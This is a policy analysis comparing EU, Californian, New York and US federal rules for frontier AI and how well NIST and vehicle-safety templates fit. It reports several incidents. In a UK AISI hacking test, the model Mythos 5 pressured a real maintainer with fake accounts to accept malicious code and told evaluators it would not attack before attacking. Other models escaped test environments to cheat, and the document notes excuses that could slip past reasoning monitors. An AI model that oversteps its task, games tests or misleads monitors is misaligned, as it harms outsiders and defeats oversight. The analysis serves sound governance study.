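The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It states these duties in a few lines and leaves the detail to codes of practice. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with comments from about a thousand participants, and the European Commission published it on July 10, 2025.

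Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory must write a framework and define "systemic risk tiers" based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory may go ahead with developing or selling the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

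Most of that would be familiar to the companies. The larger change is that signatories must send their framework, and a report on each model, to the Commission's AI Office, which can question them. Signatories must usually also bring in independent evaluators.

The code has limited legal force. Developers may rely on it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that only official European standards carry a formal presumption of conformity, and none exists yet for these models. The EU has also given up the Commission's power to extend a code to the whole industry, so the code binds only the companies that sign it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Every developer still has to meet the Act's own duties, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine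 those that don't.

### California and New York

In 2024, California considered a stricter bill than the one it eventually enacted. SB 1047 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report put more weight on transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow the report's approach. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

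A large developer must now publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover the company's thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators, protection of model weights, response to incidents, and risks from models it uses only internally. These requirements concern "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

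California's law makes companies' own promises enforceable but lets them choose what to promise. It also drops the condition for stopping. A developer must review its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but the law does not forbid releasing a model that did badly on them.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators had agreed to amendments that replaced much of its text with California's, and she presented the result as building on California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in its financial regulator.

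| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Above 10^25 operations (presumed systemic risk) | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Company size for the full duties | No minimum | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Who sets the capability thresholds | Developer, with scrutiny by the AI Office | Developer | Developer |
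| Duty to hold back an unsafe model | Yes, for signatories of the code | No | No |
| First report of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

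A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU and up to $1 million per violation in California. The California fine would be 0.005 percent of that revenue and may matter less to the company than the embarrassment of a lawsuit.

The definitions of an incident differ too. Suppose a model copies its own weights to an outside server during a test, and nobody is hurt. The EU code lists this as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory has five days to send a first report. California counts the escape of weights only if it leads to death or injury. The developer would have to report this case only on another ground, such as the model deceiving the company to get around its controls in a way that revealed a greater catastrophic risk. Gomez and colleagues, whose comparison the twenty-jurisdiction study cites, found that California's main categories of harm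 have no direct European counterpart. They also found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report.

### Which way the copying ran

Both the EU and California drew on the companies' frameworks. EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic published its policy, but the Act doesn't require general-purpose developers to have such a framework. The experts who drafted the code began later that year, when several American companies had already published theirs, and the Act required them to take "international approaches" into account. California's legislature was more explicit, which is better evidence of influence than similar wording alone. In the findings at the start of SB 53, it acknowledged that major developers had already made publishing these frameworks an industry best practice, and complained that not all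 of them reported enough.

There is less evidence that California copied the EU. California's SB 1047 called for a "safety and security protocol" in 2024, months before the first draft of the European code. California's threshold of 10^26 operations matches the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and is ten times the EU's.

SB 53 allows foreign and federal texts to influence how California regulates AI developers. A developer must explain how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and could cite the European code as one of these. The state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, taking account of thresholds in international standards and federal rules. The state's emergency office may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's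 incident-reporting rules if it is at least as strict. A developer that chooses this route must then comply with the federal text, so federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary could become binding under California law.

The Brussels effect might still bring European practice to America through the companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that researchers disagree about this. Some argue that companies can easily split AI compliance by market, selling the same model everywhere but giving full documentation only to Europeans. Others argue that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so signatories will keep them worldwide. Each view is plausible for different parts of the code. A developer can't protect a model's weights only in Europe, but it can easily send a detailed risk report to Brussels and a shorter one to California.

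### Which models the rules cover

A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but isn't a frontier model in California. Definitions elsewhere usually don't depend on computing power. The twenty-jurisdiction study covers the EU and 19 countries or territories without a frontier developer, as of July 30, 2026. Seventeen of the 20 define general-purpose AI or a related category, and 15 of those use a written description, the kind of content a model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability trigger and a power to designate particular models.

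Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan define generative AI by its output, which would cover both a small image generator and the most capable model in the world. Such definitions are of little use for a rule about catastrophic risks because they don't separate the few models that might pose those risks from the thousands that don't.

Many definitions also leave it unclear who has to act. Of the 52 the researchers collected, half describe a model, and only four describe a system built on one in the EU's sense. Most of the rest mix the two or refer vaguely to "technology". A duty on a model falls on the company that trained it, while a duty on a system can fall on a hospital or bank that only uses it.

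Only five of the 20 binding instruments define the class, compared with nearly half of the guidance, strategies and other nonbinding texts. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. The sample was not random, and the researchers based their criteria partly on the EU Act, so the EU was bound to score well. Even so, the frontier safety framework seems to have spread much more as a set of topics than as law.

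### Washington in 2026

Separately, President Trump issued an executive order in June 2026 that asked developers to give the federal government access to their most capable models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the order as a continuation of the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023, with a new focus on cybersecurity and national security.

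The order gave NIST a smaller role than its earlier AI work might suggest. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision on which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) says the government can have access for up to 30 days before release.

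The Center for American Progress reports that the administration finished the framework for this scheme in early August and declined to publish it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), companies that release their models' weights openly are unsure whether they can submit their models, and some fear that customers will prefer rivals' "government-approved" products. Secrecy has a reasonable purpose here, because a published test of hacking ability could help people cheat on the test or carry out attacks. But it also prevents state and foreign regulators from using the framework as a template for their own rules.

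The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with the leaders of six companies on September 29, is public and very short. It followed a run of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
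2. An internal team to check that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the others' reports.

Mascellino describes the text layer by layer and mentions neither NIST nor any existing safety framework as its basis. Instead, the companies are to meet regularly and set standards themselves. The layers look most like the checks on a public company's accounts, where managers run controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm gives an opinion and independent directors oversee the process, though the resemblance doesn't prove borrowing. In Mascellino's account, no layer includes a capability threshold or a point at which a company must stop, the parts that defined a frontier safety framework in 2023.

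The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its text acknowledges that laws might follow. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as complete.

In December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) agreed to deadlines. By December 31 each is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim for a first compliance review by the board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The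 commitments name no framework as the source of the minimum standards, so each company could meet the January deadline with a different set.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then approve them. Since 2002, American law has barred accountants from designing the financial systems of public companies they audit. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would gain from rules that require accredited assessors, but the accord does leave these questions open.

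### Companies writing their own rules

Critics object that the companies wrote the rules they now follow. The state laws make this problem worse in one respect. California can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to write one that is easy to comply with.

In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with High cyber capability. OpenAI denied it, arguing that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A regulator would normally clarify an ambiguous rule, but here the accused company had written the rule and could rewrite it.

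Anthropic kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its legal obligations. In December 2025 it published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California law. Two months later it rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors carried on. He has a point, since a careful company that stops may just let a careless one take the lead. But his argument also supports a law that applies to everyone, because if he is right, no company's voluntary promise to stop can be relied on under competitive pressure.

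The companies' defenders reply that in 2023 nobody else knew enough to draft safety frameworks. Only the developers could study the strongest models closely, and the first government institute for testing them, in Britain, didn't open until that November. A legislature writing detailed thresholds then would probably have chosen poor ones. This explains why companies wrote the first drafts, and it is a fair defense of the vague wording at Seoul.

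The reply is weaker for the thresholds that matter most. Judging how much a model would help a novice make a weapon takes knowledge of both models and weapons, and governments know more about weapons. OpenAI's own *A blueprint for a federal framework* says the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no private company can replicate. Technical knowledge also doesn't give a company any special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

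The same blueprint could also bring the companies' template into federal law, because it proposes a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal statute, as Khan (2026) describes it in *Markup*. Members of Congress from both parties have circulated their own draft, which would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). If Congress copied California's version, developers across the country would have to publish their thresholds and keep to them, but they would still choose the thresholds.

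## How well the copied templates fit frontier AI

Companies wrote frontier safety frameworks for their own most capable models. The other templates were first written for cars, computer security and decisions such as lending, and people disagree about how much those origins matter. Some think a sound process for managing risk works for any technology. Others think a borrowed text keeps assumptions about its original subject, most of which don't hold for frontier AI.

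### The case for reusing a framework

The AI RMF is easy to reuse because very little of it concerns any particular technology. A lender and a frontier developer can both name a responsible executive, work out what could go wrong, test for it, and decide whether to go ahead. NIST calls the framework "use-case agnostic" and a living document, so NIST expected people to adapt it. If a technology brings new risks, someone can write a profile to cover them. The Generative AI Profile took nine months to write, while the framework took two years.

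Starting afresh would also mean repeating the negotiations. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) builds on the AI RMF because 18 months of drafting, with comments from government, industry and civil society, made it "detailed, credible, and consensus-driven". A new framework might suit frontier models when drafting began but be out of date by the time it was finished. For the buildings that house AI chips, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds gaps in the current standards but also recommends building a profile on a proven baseline until someone develops a standard specific to AI.

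Even people who want much stricter risk management draw on NIST's framework. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, match three of their four components to NIST's Map, Measure and Manage functions, and follow NIST in making governance the fourth. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for managing high-risk AI, strongly endorses NIST's position that work on a system should stop while the system poses unacceptable risk.

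### The case that the assumptions come too

*Affirmative safety* also points to a problem with the breadth of NIST's guidance, which was written for systems of every kind, including small ones that affect hardly anyone. Guidance that broad leaves the difficult details to its users, and the details it does give tend to suit ordinary systems.

| Assumption | Where it appears | Why frontier AI strains it |
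|---|---|---|
| Someone has stated the intended use | Map 1.1 in the AI RMF; "design intent" in the driving levels | Users find purposes that the developer never listed |
| The system works in a bounded setting | The operational design domain | An agent with internet access can reach most of what is online |
| A separate deployer knows the context | The EU Act; Colorado's 2024 law | The developer knows the model and the deployer knows the setting, but perhaps nobody knows how the two will interact |
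| Harm appears after release | Crash reports; Manage 4.1 on monitoring | A model can do damage while its developer is still testing it |
| Each organization sets its own risk tolerance | Map 1.5 | One company's choice can expose people who never dealt with it |

A profile can add a heading on biological weapons, but it keeps the template's order of work, which is to state the purpose, describe the setting, and then look for the risks that follow from them. Developers often discover a general-purpose model's abilities only after training, so an early list of purposes may steer the search toward the wrong risks. A regulator who receives a full set of records is also less likely to ask about anything missing from them.

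Both sides accept that the original texts made these assumptions. They disagree about whether the assumptions are mostly in the subcategories and examples, where a profile can replace them, or in the structure, which every profile inherits.

### A cyber test in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise that month on simulated networks, with seven models and 122 runs. To measure the models' full ability, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, across 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

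In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the Institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or specifically told it not to interfere with the outside world. An error in the setup sometimes led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. That explains only part of the behavior, because Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

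The Institute then replayed the worst case in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, added evidence to the model's progress notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more evidence they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone. But it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models tested showed a similar gap between their answers and their behaviour. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, perhaps partly because it more often suspected a test.

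These were simulated replays of one unusual event, and the size of the gap depended on how the researchers worded the question. The instruction not to attack was also in the model's notes, where an operator would rarely put it. Still, the results cast some doubt on checking a model's intentions by asking about them.

None of the American templates bound the Institute, but we can still consider what would have happened if the people involved had followed each one faithfully.

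| Template | Closest provisions | When they would have applied | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS 2.0 | Operational design domain, fallback, data recording | Before the agent first went online | Systems that deceive people |
| AI RMF | Map 1.1 and 3.5, Measure 2.6, Manage 2.4 and 4.3 | While planning the test, and again afterwards | Continuous monitoring during a test |
| Colorado's 2024 law | None | Never | Any harm other than discrimination |
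| Frontier safety framework | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Before and during the test | The danger of the test |

The driving checklist fits better than its subject would suggest. NHTSA wrote ADS 2.0 for testing as well as sale, and letting an agent onto the open internet resembles a first drive on public roads. To follow the checklist, the Institute would have had to write down where the agent was allowed to act (its operational design domain) and plan for what to do if it strayed (the fallback). But none of the 12 elements covers what Mythos 5 did. A car leaves its operational design domain because it starts to snow or the mapped streets run out, whereas Mythos 5 left because going outside looked like a way to finish the task, and it tried to talk a stranger into helping.

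The AI RMF would have helped most at the planning stage. Under Map 1.1, UK AISI would have recorded the open internet connection as part of the setting, and under Map 3.5 it would have decided how people would oversee the agents. The framework also emphasizes regular review. UK AISI admits that it accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. A team that repeated Map for each new model might have caught this.

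The AI RMF treats a test as a way for an organization to learn about a risk. Its main items on continuous monitoring, Measure 2.4 and Manage 4.1, concern systems in production or after deployment. A tester could therefore have followed both items fully without anyone watching the agents as they worked. The Institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic only after the agent had acted, and the Institute is now building monitoring that can block such actions as they happen.

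Colorado's law would not have applied to anyone involved, because Mythos 5 wasn't making a decision about a person's job, loan or housing. Its one relevant idea was the duty to tell people that they were dealing with an AI, which might have helped the maintainer. But that duty covered only systems intended to interact with consumers, and nobody had intended Mythos 5 to have this conversation with the maintainer.

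A frontier safety framework would have applied earliest, since testing for dangerous hacking ability is one of its main requirements. But its safeguards mostly protect the public from a released model and the model's weights from theft. The Institute had to turn off some of those safeguards to get an accurate measurement, so the framework's protections were weakest at the riskiest moment. California's reporting duty probably wouldn't have applied either. Nobody was hurt, and the state's provision on deceptive models concerns models that deceive their own developer, while this one deceived an outsider.

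The division between developer and deployer fit worst. Anthropic knew how it had trained the model, and the Institute knew what the test environment looked like. The Institute had not thought that a model with alignment training (training to act as its developers intend) clearly needed explicit instructions to leave outsiders alone. It was therefore relying heavily on a property of the model that only another organization could have examined in depth. The maintainer, who bore the risk, belonged to neither organization and had no say in how much of it to tolerate.

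Other cases from 2026 also undermine the assumption that harm comes after release. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, describes OpenAI's July 21 disclosure that models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into another company's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems after a misconfiguration connected a supposedly closed test to the internet. All of these models were taking hacking tests, often without their usual safeguards, so the cases show little about how often models misbehave in ordinary use. But they do show that a rule that applies only from the point of sale would come too late to prevent such harm.

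### Stretching the AI RMF

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have tried hardest to make the AI RMF fit. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) keeps NIST's numbering and adds new tasks under it. Under Map 1.1, developers consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. Under Map 1.5, they set thresholds for risks they will treat as unacceptable. Under Govern 2.1, they take on the tasks for which they have much better information than the companies that build on their models.

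Those additions answer three of the objections, which supports the view that the assumptions are in the details and that a profile can change them. The Berkeley team also updates its text every year, starting with version 1.1, which CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* announced. But the developer still picks the thresholds without needing outside approval, and a profile of a voluntary framework cannot change that.

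A separate Berkeley profile for AI agents followed in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile argues that approaches built around a single model cannot deal adequately with agents. It covers risks that NIST's subcategories don't name, such as agents that undermine oversight, copy themselves or collude with each other, and advises organizations to treat agents as untrusted.

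Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents, but argues that its controls are still designed for the older kind of system. The profile recommends that people check on an agent once it passes a limit, such as a set time without supervision. The article argues that the agent may already have made the decisions that matter by then. It adds that shutting down one agent doesn't stop other agents it has passed work to, and that permissions set in advance suit agents whose tasks stay the same.

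The July test supports the point about shutdown. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Stopping the first agent would not have removed the messages or accounts. The article recommends human approval before any sensitive action, but that would have required someone to foresee that proposing a change to a stranger's software counted as sensitive. The article's author also promotes a rival catalog of 48 controls, so the comparison is not neutral.

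NIST has also had to go beyond the AI RMF. It released draft guidance on misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025. The guidance is mainly for companies that develop foundation models, the large general models on which others build. It recommends that they anticipate how someone could misuse a model before they build it, protect the weights from theft, and delay deployment until the risk is under control. This resembles a frontier safety framework more than it does the AI RMF's 72 subcategories.

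AI 800-1 also addresses deliberate misuse, in which a person uses a model to build a weapon or break into a network. In the July test, everyone who used the model had a legitimate purpose, so safeguards against malicious users, such as checking who customers are, would not have helped.

In March 2026 NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), a report on the parts of monitoring that organizations still don't know how to do. AI 800-4, which also begins at deployment, divides the job that Manage 4.1 covers in a single line into several kinds of monitoring, including whether the system works, whether it is secure and how people use it, and collects the gaps and open questions in each. The lender in the earlier example could satisfy Manage 4.1 for a credit model by comparing defaults with predictions every few months. AI 800-4 shows that satisfying it for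 an agent depends on methods that researchers have yet to work out.

### Studies that measure the gaps

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) reviewed the AI RMF, a British data-protection toolkit and a European checklist for trustworthy AI line by line. Five researchers worked independently between May 2023 and May 2024, then compared notes, and four industry experts reviewed the results. The researchers logged 136 security concerns, which they defined as recommendations that could weaken security if followed as written. By their measure, the AI RMF left 69.23 percent of its identified risks unaddressed.

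The researchers agreed closely, scoring 0.88 for the AI RMF on a standard measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0.8 is a common benchmark for reliability. Their coding was consistent, but five people can all overrate the same problem. The 69.23 percent figure is a share of the concerns the team listed, so it doesn't estimate how much real-world risk the framework misses. It equals 9 out of 13 or 18 out of 26, and counts that small don't support two decimal places.

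*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* acknowledges that the documents were never meant as security manuals and blames organizations that use them that way. NIST refers readers to its Cybersecurity Framework for most security advice, which an audit of the AI RMF alone leaves out. The audit also ended two months before NIST published the Generative AI Profile. Its most durable finding is that the texts don't define some processes well enough for anyone to carry them out. The financial industry had a similar experience, needing 230 control objectives to make the AI RMF's 72 subcategories auditable.

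Campos and colleagues compared the companies' own frontier frameworks with risk management in older industries. They found that no frontier developer had set an explicit limit on acceptable risk, which is where those industries start. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure at less than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Each AI developer instead set its tolerance implicitly, through the safeguards it chose, so outsiders could hardly see it.

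Campos and colleagues propose that a developer first state the limit, then work out which test results would threaten it and which safeguards would have to be in place by then. For example, the limit might be "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The number only illustrates the format, but a developer would have much less evidence for such a limit than the FAA, which has decades of flight data behind its figure. The developer would have to rely heavily on experts' guesses, and a precise limit on a quantity that nobody can measure might give false comfort. Campos and colleagues accept that full quantification is hard for now, but argue that a stated guess is still easier to challenge than a hidden one. They are right, provided the developer publishes the reasoning along with the number.

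Stelling, Murray and colleagues turned that proposal into a scoring system in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0 for no mention to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI had 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score if a company copied the best of its peers |
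|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing them | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column shows that a company could triple the median score using only commitments that some competitor has already made, so the low scores can't all be due to immature science. Governance has the largest gap between the median and the best, and it is also where older industries offer the most to copy, including internal audit, a named risk officer and board oversight. The technical work is harder. No company did more than briefly mention how it would look for kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet, and most plans for controlling a misaligned model amounted to research directions. The July test concerned the risk from a misaligned model.

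The study has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They graded documents, so a careful company that writes little can score below a careless one with a good writer. They also chose an aspirational benchmark and set the weights themselves. Both this study and the one by Campos and colleagues come from SaferAI, which wants AI companies to adopt this style of risk management and helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they graded. The rankings still have some value, but the gap between the median and the best peer is more informative than any one company's score.

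Some 2026 work on agents finds different gaps. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists what security standards still need to cover agents: whether an agent stays on its task, where it may act, and how agents communicate with each other. All three went wrong in the July test. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight recent models for the same behavior in 100 simulated scenarios and found it in other models too. Such tests measure what models do, which a line-by-line audit of a text can't, but a simulation is only useful if the model doesn't recognize it. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays of the incident because that model too often suspected it was in a simulation.

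### How long the texts have lasted

If lock-in were strong, early texts would survive even where they fit badly. The record is more mixed than that.

| Text | How long it lasted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7, on banks' models | 15 years | Regulators replaced it and left generative and agentic AI out of the new version |
| SAE's six levels | Nearly 13 years so far | Revisions have kept all six |
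| ADS 2.0's 12 elements | 9 years so far | NHTSA is preparing a successor |
| AI RMF 1.0 | Nearly 4 years so far | NIST is revising it |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | About 2½ years | The company dropped it |
| Colorado's 2024 law | 2 years | The legislature replaced it before the state had enforced it |
| Federal Automated Vehicles Policy | 1 year | A new administration replaced it |
| M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI | 1 year | A new administration replaced it |

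A template's survival doesn't prove that it is locked in. ADS 2.0 is a weak example of lock-in because only a couple of dozen companies ever wrote a self-assessment, and changing the list would have been easy. The driving levels are a better example because carmakers, lawmakers and journalists all use the numbers, and even Koopman proposed categories to use alongside them.

The AI RMF is heading the same way. The Berkeley profiles, the financial version and the crosswalks all depend on its numbering. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for dividing responsibility in applications built on language models, attributes the framework's practical force to procurement guidance, sector regulators and references in state laws. It also says the 2025 policy changes did not affect the AI RMF because NIST, not the White House, had published it. That is only partly right, since the White House told NIST in July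 2025 to delete several topics, but 16 months later the 2023 text is still in place. NIST may be cautious about changing a text that other documents depend on, although ordinary delay could explain the wait just as well.

The strongest evidence against lock-in is SR 11-7, which regulators gave up despite banks' 15 years of compliance work based on it. Colorado's legislature also gave up a European-style scheme quickly once the opposition was strong enough. But it kept the split between developers and deployers, which worked badly in the July test, even after dropping the duties.

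For frontier AI, the opposite problem looks at least as serious. Commitments disappear before anyone has built on them. Stelling and colleagues found companies that had weakened their frameworks without explaining why, so outsiders can't tell whether the changes were sensible corrections or retreats. A little lock-in would have been useful at xAI, whose draft framework had specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities that the final version, in August 2025, left out. A month earlier, the company had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

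### What might transfer from vehicle oversight

NHTSA's crash reporting order is a more promising template for frontier AI than its checklist, because the reports have already led to investigations and recalls. Governments now learn of most AI incidents as haphazardly as NHTSA once learned of crashes. The Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI deserve credit for publishing their cases, but no rule required them to.

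Voluntary searches can also miss serious incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for an outside reviewer, it found a batch that the scan had overlooked, containing a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

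A crash is easy to recognize, and police and insurers usually hear of it. AI incidents have no such obvious trigger for reporting. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that the public databases rely on people entering cases by hand, and that no standard method exists for rating an incident's severity or finding its cause. A workable rule might require a report whenever an AI agent acts without permission on a person or system outside its task, even if no harm follows. The July test would have counted under that rule, as would the others from 2026. The rule would also produce many trivial reports at first, and an AI regulator should expect to trim its requirements more than once, as NHTSA did.

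The safety case may transfer even better, because it doesn't depend on a fixed list of topics. Stelling and colleagues describe three common safety arguments for frontier models: the model can't cause the harm, outside controls would prevent the harm, or the model is unlikely to try.

Suppose the Institute had written a safety case before the July test, claiming that no agent would harm anybody outside the simulated network. It couldn't have argued that the models were incapable, since it was testing them for advanced hacking skills, or that outside controls would stop them, since the internet was open and no one was watching live. The written case would have rested only on the argument that the model was unlikely to try, and a reviewer might have asked for evidence. The replays suggest that good answers from the model in an interview would have been poor evidence, because Mythos 5 often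 gave the right answer about attacks that it went on to carry out.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often wrote, on weak grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept such an excuse, and Anthropic had concluded that one of its own monitors would probably have missed similar behavior in an earlier incident. A safety case that relies on monitoring would therefore need tests in which the model has a plausible excuse for its behavior.

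Other parts of vehicle oversight don't transfer well to frontier AI. California lets a company apply for the next permit after 50,000 test miles because one mile of city driving is a fair guide to the next. Mythos 5 stayed in bounds in 34 of its 43 runs, but nobody could say how many clean runs would have justified another with a harder task or a newer model. Safety cases also need a reviewer with the power to reject them. A company needs the DMV's approval to test driverless cars in California, but no American agency can refuse permission for a frontier model to go online.
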